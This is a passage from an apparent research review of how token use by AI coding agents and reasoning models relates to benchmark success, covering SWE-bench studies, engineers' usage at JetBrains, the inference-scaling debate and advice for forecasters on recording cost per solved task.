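When agents differ in ability, longer trajectories can succeed more often even if the number of steps doesn't affect success. Suppose a strong agent takes 50 steps on every task and solves 80% of them, while a weak one takes 30 steps and solves 40%. If their successes are independent, the strong agent alone solves 48% of the tasks and the weak one alone solves 8%. On the tasks that just one of them solves, the longer trajectory is therefore the successful one 86% of the time.

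The result shows that the longer failures in the previous comparison do not prove that length is harmful. It does not show that an agent would solve more tasks by taking more steps, because each agent ran only once on each task in this dataset, and Mehtiyev and Assunção could not compare a long and a short attempt by the same agent on the same task.

### The same agent on the same task

Bai and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempt each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks four times. All of them used the same scaffold, OpenHands.

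For each model and task, the researchers ranked the four runs from cheapest to most expensive. They then used a mixed-effects regression to estimate how much accuracy at each higher rank differed from accuracy at the lowest. This regression allows for different baselines between groups of runs, such as those of different models. Every combination of model and task contributes one run to each rank, so the four ranks contain the same mix of tasks and models, and neither task difficulty nor model ability can explain a difference in accuracy between them.

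Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second-cheapest and then levelled off. In a separate analysis of output tokens, it fell again at the higher costs. All eight models solved 230 of the 500 tasks and none solved another 100, so on most tasks the cost of a run probably could not matter much. The average benefit may therefore understate the effect on tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

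The comparison still does not control for how a run unfolds. As with bad starts in mathematics, an early mistake can make a run both use many tokens and fail. In some of the runs that used the fewest tokens, the agent may have submitted its first idea without testing it. A mixture of hasty runs and stuck ones could produce this curve even if the extra work in the longer runs was useful.

Raising the token limit avoids this problem. When McFadyen and colleagues raised it, scores barely changed on SWE-Bench Pro but kept rising on TerminalBench.

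#### How much runs vary

When an agent ran the same task four times, its highest token count was on average about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times its lowest. A factor of two may overstate how differently the agent behaved, because input grows with the square of the number of rounds. In the earlier example, a run of 58 rounds uses twice as many tokens as a run of 40. Token use also varied more from run to run on tasks that used more tokens on average.

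Agents cannot predict their own token use well. Bai and colleagues asked the same models to inspect each project and estimate the tokens they would need. The correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39 at best, and the models consistently underestimated.

Some models also use more tokens than others regardless of the task. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked similarly by token use on the tasks that all of them solved and on those that none solved. Kimi K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined high accuracy with low token use. Among the other models, higher token use generally went with higher accuracy.

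### What agents do with their steps

Two trajectories of similar length can contain very different work. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps to make a one-line change. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and then ran several checks. GPT-4 took 36 steps on the same task in the same scaffold. It found the right file but introduced 28 syntax errors in repeated edits, never ran the project's tests and failed the task.

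Mehtiyev and Assunção looked for such differences across all 19 agents and correlated each agent's habits with its resolve rate.

| Habit | Rank correlation with resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of all steps on tests and other checks | +0.50 |

Claude 3 Opus typically edited immediately and solved 15.1% of the tasks. One of the agents using Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about the ninth step to edit and was among the best. The share of steps spent on checking ranged from 0.1% to 39.3%. An agent using Doubao-Seed-Code was an exception to the general pattern, since it hardly checked anything and still solved 78.5% of the tasks.

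These correlations plausibly indicate which steps are useful, but they do not show that a weak agent would improve by adopting a strong agent's habits. The agents that read first also tend to use newer and more capable models, and their habits hardly changed with the size of the fix a task required, so habit and ability are difficult to separate.

Comparisons of the same model in different scaffolds give somewhat better evidence. SWE-agent's instructions are about 350 characters long, while those of OpenHands are 5,602 characters long and describe an eight-phase workflow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands. For the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, the difference was only 3.8 percentage points, and the median trajectories were similar in length, at 56 and 60 steps. Detailed guidance may therefore help a weaker model more, though the two scaffolds also give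 models different tools.

Bai and colleagues found that agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often in their more expensive runs. For Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, about half of all file actions were repeats even on tasks that every model solved. Some repeats are useful, such as when an agent corrects an edit after a test fails, but counting repeats does not distinguish these from unproductive ones.

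### Tasks that take hours

Desai and colleagues tested whether the agents that use the most tokens do best on tasks much longer than those in SWE-bench Verified. They chose 20 tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler or a working copy of the chat program Slack. They ran 13 combinations of agent and model five times on each task, for 1,300 runs in all. The average run used 27.2 million tokens and the longest used 877.4 million. Every combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts.

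Across all tasks, the 20% of each task's runs that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the 20% that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. If the comparison included all 1,300 runs, each group had 260 runs, with about 29 successes in the first group and 22 in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four.

The ranking controls for the task but apparently mixes all 13 combinations of model and scaffold, which differ greatly in token use. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in the Terminus 2 scaffold and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Anthropic's Claude Code. The low and high fifths therefore differ in their mix of agents as well as in how much work the agents did.

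Time limits also affect the comparison. Each run had a time limit of 2 to 10 hours, which the agent did not know. Of 526 sampled failures that Desai and colleagues attributed to the agents, 165 were timeouts. As with truncated answers, nobody knows how many of these runs would have succeeded with more time.

Still, some of the longest runs were unproductive. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% in runs with the least consecutive repetition to 3.2% in those with the most. Repetition can be a symptom of being stuck as well as a cause of failure. But a scaffold can detect it without access to the right answer, so it is a more practical reason to stop a run than length alone.

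The language model that reviewed these 526 failures found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of them. Better tests by the agent could plausibly have exposed some of the defects before submission, but would have used more tokens.

### Comparisons between agents on other work

Comparisons of different agents are common because they require only each agent's average score and token count, but they are the hardest comparisons to interpret.

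*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 tasks that go beyond fixing a bug in one project, including updating a project after a change in software it depends on and building a project from a written description. Plotted against token use, average scores rose at first and then flattened or declined. Each point on the plot is a different combination of model and scaffold, so a single weak model that uses many tokens can pull down the right end of the curve.

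In a more useful comparison from the same study, the researchers changed only the prompt. GPT-5.4 could search the web with either prompt, but one encouraged it to do so while coding. With that prompt, it searched about 2.8 times as often and used its other tools about as often as before, and its average score rose from 48.48 to 56.65. The extra searches brought in information that the project's code did not contain. However, models that searched more than others did not consistently gain more from having search.

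*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems in running cloud systems, such as a service with the wrong network port. An agent had to identify the cause and repair the system. Half of the tests included "noise", brief unrelated faults that could mislead the agent. The table gives average tokens per run and the share of runs in which both the diagnosis and the repair were right.

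| Agent and model | Tokens | Solved | Tokens, with noise | Solved, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 413,000 | 27.4% | 443,000 | 26.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 812,000 | 54.8% | 464,000 | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,470,000 | 60.7% | 1,710,000 | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 1,980,000 | 53.3% | 1,880,000 | 45.9% |

Clark and colleagues conclude that token use does not predict success, but the correlation between tokens and success across their eight results is about 0.7. It falls to about 0.4 without Kimi K2.5, which is the weakest model and uses relatively few tokens. With so few results, neither correlation is strong evidence.

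Claude Code and Stratus both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they can be compared more closely. Without noise, Claude Code used 1.8 times as many tokens as Stratus, and its solve rate was 5.9 points higher. Stratus filters the system's logs and measurements before the model reads them, while Claude Code loads them directly, so much of Claude Code's extra token use is unfiltered input rather than additional reasoning.

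### Overthinking scores

*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) measured the quality of agents' work instead of its length, using a language model to score 4,018 trajectories for overthinking. Higher scores were associated with lower resolve rates in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models had overthinking scores nearly three times as high as those of non-reasoning models.

The overthinking score is based on three patterns: planning at length without acting, taking actions without waiting for the results of earlier ones, and giving up or finishing without checking. The result is often relevant to arguments about length, but the score does not measure length, and an agent that gives up early can get a high score for a short trajectory. The scores may also reflect signs that an attempt was failing, which would produce the correlation even if overthinking did no harm.

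The score may still help choose between attempts. When the researchers generated two solutions per task at low reasoning effort and kept the one with the lower score, the resolve rate was 27.3%. This method uses extra tokens for a second attempt rather than a longer first one.

### Token use by engineers at work

Some companies treat token use as a sign of productivity. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova et al., 2026) reports that Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending targets and that an employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens. Benchmarks cannot show whether token use is a good sign of productivity, because they give every agent the same tasks and count only those it completes.

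Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks in the summer of 2026. They compared the tokens each engineer's coding agents used in a week with the number of commits, or saved sets of changes to the code, that the engineer made. Their main model was

expected tokens = exp(cᵢ + d × ln(commits) + wₜ)

Here cᵢ is engineer i's usual level, and wₜ is the effect of anything that affected all engineers in week t, such as the release of a new model. The regression therefore compares different weeks for the same engineer. If token use rose in proportion to commits, d would be 1. The estimate was 0.26, so engineers used about 20% more tokens in weeks when they made twice as many commits.

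Engineers made about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice their usual number of tokens, with a confidence interval from 2% to 25%. If the same relationship held up to ten times the usual number, that increase would correspond to about 35% more commits.

Token use also varied widely between weeks with similar numbers of commits. Agarwal and colleagues divided the weeks into five groups by commit count and found that, within each group, a week at the 90th percentile of token use had 39 to 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. Commits, lines changed and two similar measures predicted 38% of the variation in token use between engineers and 13% of the variation between one engineer's weeks.

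A weak link between tokens and commits does not establish a weak link between tokens and useful work, because one commit may correct a spelling mistake and another may finish a month's project. Using the number of lines changed to correct for this kind of noise raised d to 0.48, still well below 1. Differences in task difficulty may also hide a benefit of using more tokens, as they do when one agent attempts different tasks. An engineer who spends a week on one difficult bug may use many tokens and make a single commit, and the data do not show what that week would have produced without the agent.

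Engineers also used the agents for work that never leads to a commit. In an anonymous company survey, technical staff reported using a coding agent for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations, most often to analyse data, brainstorm or do research. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to about two-fifths of token use did not vary with the week's commits. That share includes research, planning, failed attempts and the minimum tokens needed to use an agent at all. When survey respondents were asked what had made them lose time, 49% of those who gave a substantive answer described wrong or low-quality output.

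Since the engineers chose how much to use the agents, these results do not show what would happen if a company told them to use more. JetBrains also makes AI coding tools, so some of the use may have been product testing.

Rereading again accounted for most of the tokens. The median call to a model sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. In weeks when engineers used more tokens than their commits predicted, 31% of calls came from sessions longer than two hours, compared with 18% in their other weeks. They also used a newly released model more in those weeks. The models wrote 0.6% of the tokens in the heavier weeks and 0.9% in the others, so nearly all of the extra tokens were input.

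## Token use over time and what it means for forecasts

Models' benchmark scores and output lengths have both risen sharply since 2023. If the extra tokens produced most of the higher scores, further progress depends partly on how many more tokens developers and customers can afford. Progress depends less on this spending if models have become more capable at the same output length.

### How output length has changed

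In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. The table gives average output tokens per question for four pairs of models in its data, on the hardest MATH problems, GPQA and a practice version of AIME.

| Older and newer model | Months apart | MATH, level 5 | GPQA | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4.1 | 22 | 349 → 1,300 | 216 → 797 | No GPT-4 data |
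| Claude 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning off) | 19 | 259 → 823 | 200 → 591 | 364 → 1,436 |
| o1-preview, o3 | 7 | 3,640 → 3,219 | 2,990 → 7,607 | 8,308 → 13,525 |
| o1-mini, o4-mini | 7 | 1,852 → 3,281 | 1,857 → 7,855 | 8,013 → 14,084 |

The output of GPT and Claude models without long reasoning grew by a factor of about 2 to 2.3 per year. For OpenAI's reasoning models, average growth across the three tests was about 2.1 times per year from o1-preview to o3 and 4.3 times from o1-mini to o4-mini. These two rates are much less certain because they extrapolate from seven months and depend heavily on the test. On the MATH problems, for example, o3 wrote 12% less than o1-preview.

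Turning reasoning on increased token use more than a year of growth did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output on the MATH problems rose from 823 tokens to 13,667, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 91%. But o3 solved 98% of the same problems with less than a quarter of the tokens Claude used with reasoning on.

The number of tokens needed for a given score has since fallen. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The total cost fell only to about a third, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost roughly three times as much as an o4-mini token. More recently, GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test of exploiting software flaws while using fewer output tokens.

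Total token use can still grow if people give models more work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month.

### The dispute over inference scaling

Inference scaling means using more computation on each answer to get better results. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord attributes most of the gain from reasoning models to inference scaling.

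Ord compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic made the newer model by adding reasoning training to the older one. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different output lengths, with length on a logarithmic axis. He then used the line to estimate what the model would have scored with as few tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet used.

In Epoch AI's figures for the MATH problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rises about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 451 tokens and scored 57%. On this trend, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score 63% at that length, a gain of 6 points. The other 28 points of improvement, from 63% to 91%, came with about 30 times as many tokens.

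| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* had used the same two models and split the gain about evenly between training and longer reasoning. It credited training with all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning switched off, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet already wrote two to three times as much in that mode. Ord's line corrects for this. Epoch AI also measured gains by the extra training computation that would have produced them, while Ord used percentage points.

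Ord's percentages do not show what the extra tokens would have achieved without the training. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained nothing from writing 13,667 tokens. Training would then have added 6 points at the short length and 34 at the long one, and the 28-point difference would have required both training and tokens. Ord counts those 28 points as inference scaling because customers must pay for the tokens every time. That makes sense for estimating costs, but an older model would not necessarily have improved as much with a larger token budget.

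Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that token use also rises because models take on larger tasks. He proposes comparing a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task.

Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. One model does a one-hour task for $5, and its successor does a ten-hour task for $50. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but each model costs 5% of the human price, and the next model could repeat the gain. If the successor cost $800 for the ten-hour task, that would be 80% of the human price, leaving little room for another such increase. Greenblatt would call only the $800 case inference scaling.

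He expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which extra tokens help less and less. Better models move that point towards longer tasks. He suspects most progress in 2025 came from this shift, with exceptions such as some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence of which kind of progress occurred.

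Ord and Greenblatt could both be right. The two models Ord compared answered the same questions, so larger tasks cannot explain the extra tokens, but his data cover only one early step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Even after that step, the model may still have cost far less than a person. At $15 per million output tokens, for example, 13,667 tokens cost about 20 cents. Greenblatt's claim is about later progress on longer tasks, and testing it would require data on whether the cost per task has risen faster than the length of the tasks that models can do.

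#### What the trends show

Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points per year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best other models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One would expect this exception if larger budgets caused the acceleration, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

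We cannot use these trends to separate the effects of longer outputs from those of better training, because developers introduced both within a few months. The timing also does not exactly match the arrival of reasoning models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures the length of task that models can complete. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of faster growth in this length to about February or March 2024, months before o1-preview. Several models on the faster trend had no built-in reasoning.

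*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, plots scores against tokens. Each additional token adds less to the score than the last, but some models score much higher than others with the same number of tokens. Progress therefore seems to include both higher scores at a given length and longer outputs.

### What each view implies for a forecast

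Suppose a model's score rose by 10 points last year while its tokens per task rose tenfold. The table shows the gain to expect next year, depending on how many of those 10 points came from using more tokens and how much token use grows next year. The estimates assume that the score depends on the logarithm of tokens and that ability per token keeps improving at the same rate.

| Source of last year's 10 points | Tokens rise tenfold | Tokens rise threefold | Tokens stay the same |
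|---|---|---|---|
| All from more tokens | 10.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 8 from tokens, 2 from ability | 10.0 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 from tokens, 8 from ability | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

All three forecasts agree as long as token use keeps growing tenfold, so extending the past trend in scores does not predict a slowdown.

Computing capacity limits how fast tokens per task can grow. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year. If the number of tasks stayed the same, each could use 4.6 times as many tokens, which would add 6.6 points in the example where all the gain comes from tokens. More users would leave less capacity for each task. OpenAI researchers' spending doubled every month, a rate that exceeds a 4.6-fold increase in under three months. Growth that fast can continue only by taking a growing share of capacity.

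Gains in ability per token do not make each answer longer, but they require more training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He concludes that most further gains from reinforcement learning will need many more reasoning tokens.

The estimate relies largely on OpenAI's graphs for o1. Using 100 times as much inference raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the training slope as half the inference slope, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes two 100-fold increases in training, or 10,000 times as much. Calculating from the rounded percentages instead gives about 4,300 times. Epoch AI also objects that the graphs have no numbers on their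 horizontal axes and that, in a smaller experiment, a better training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

#### Falling prices

Lower prices let customers buy more tokens for the same money. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. They regressed cost on score and date, leaving out models that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

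| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost for the same score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The SWE-bench Verified data are compatible with no fall in price. To estimate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, whose prices should stay closer to the cost of running them, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining fall in price was about threefold per year.

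Reaching a given score on these benchmarks became much cheaper, but reaching the best available score did not. The cost of running the benchmarks on new models stayed flat or rose because those models were larger and reasoned for longer.

If a result costs 100 times too much today, it would become affordable in two years if costs fell tenfold each year, or in about three years if they fell fivefold. Expensive results may therefore indicate what models will do cheaply a few years later. Epoch AI cautions that the fall in costs could slow, since very small models may never have strong general abilities. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

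### Progress without written reasoning

One way to test for gains in ability per token is to allow no reasoning tokens. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. They used prompts and output format restrictions to stop the models from reasoning before answering.

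The researchers estimated how long each question takes a person, then fitted a curve to find a model's time horizon, which is how long a question takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. GPT-5.5's time horizon was about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

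Models have improved substantially without using more reasoning tokens, so longer reasoning cannot account for all recent progress. Some of the improvement may come from broader factual knowledge, since the benchmarks include factual questions.

Models allowed to reason and use tools have improved faster. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is more than three doublings a year, compared with about one for the horizon without reasoning.

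Ward and colleagues attribute most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. This partly supports Ord, but written reasoning can become better as well as longer. If a model learns to use 1,000 tokens of reasoning more effectively, a test that allows no written reasoning won't measure the improvement. The yearly doubling is therefore more likely to understate than overstate the growth in ability per token.

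The two sets of tasks are too different for a closer comparison. METR's are largely software tasks that take hours, while Ward and colleagues' main results come mostly from short-answer questions. Nobody had timed people on some of those questions, so Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times. The periods also differ, and the uncertainty is large. METR's earlier doubling time of 182 days lies within Ward and colleagues' confidence interval, but its newer one does not. The 540-to-1 ratio of 27 hours to three minutes therefore does not measure how much reasoning adds. A better test would run the same model on the same tasks with reasoning on and off.

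Ward and colleagues also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini used to answer it correctly across eight attempts. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. The o3-mini token count at which models reach this 50% success rate without reasoning has doubled every 437 days. The number of tokens a task requires therefore depends on the model and changes as models improve.

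### Why token counts make poor units

Token use differs greatly even between models of the same period. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on nine benchmarks and found that one model could use 900% more thinking tokens than another on the same question. On one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both gave the right answer by a similar method, but Gemini's answer cost about 2.5 times as much despite its lower price per token.

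Such differences often make price lists misleading. Chen, Zhang and colleagues made 252 comparisons between two models, and in 21.8% of them the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. In a revised version of their paper, with 12 tasks, the share is 32%. When they left out the cost of thinking tokens, the average number of these reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

Some of the variation comes from the reasoning settings. GPT-5.2 ran at high effort, GPT-5 Mini at medium and Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning. The largest reversal, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku, therefore compares a model that was reasoning with one that was not. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that the study used a single reasoning setting for each model and analysed cost separately from quality, so the reversals do not show which model was better value.

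Token use also varies when a model answers the same question more than once. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran three models six times each on the same AIME questions. For a given question, the longest run used on average 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest, and 9.7 times as many in the most extreme case. This variation makes the cost of a single answer hard to predict, but it matters less for a whole benchmark. The standard deviation between runs was about 29% of a question's average, so over 60 questions of similar length, random variation in the total would be only about 4%.

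The larger problem for forecasters is that some models consistently use more tokens than others. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. Average token use could therefore rise simply because more people switched to wordier models. For coding agents, most of the tokens counted are text that the agents reread, and human ratings of task difficulty are a poor predictor of the total.

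### What a forecaster should record

With scores at several token budgets, forecasters can separate gains at a fixed length from gains that need longer outputs, as Ord did. Testing only at a small budget can miss progress, as McFadyen and colleagues found on FrontierMath, while testing only at a large one does not show how much of the score depended on the extra tokens. Evaluators should also record input and output tokens separately, since their prices differ.

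Cost per solved task is more informative than cost per attempt:

cost per solved task = total cost of all attempts / number of tasks solved

A model that costs $0.40 per attempt and solves 40% of its tasks costs $1.00 per solved task. A model that costs $0.60 per attempt and solves 90% costs only $0.67 per solved task. The tasks must be the same for both models, and evaluators should report the success rate with the cost, because a model that solves only the easiest tasks can have a low cost per solved task. Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the prices and resources behind their scores, which would let others make these calculations.

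The record should also include the scaffold and effort setting. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort differed by about 36 points between two scaffolds. If a forecaster compared an older model in one scaffold with a newer model in the other, a gain of that size could come entirely from the change of scaffold.
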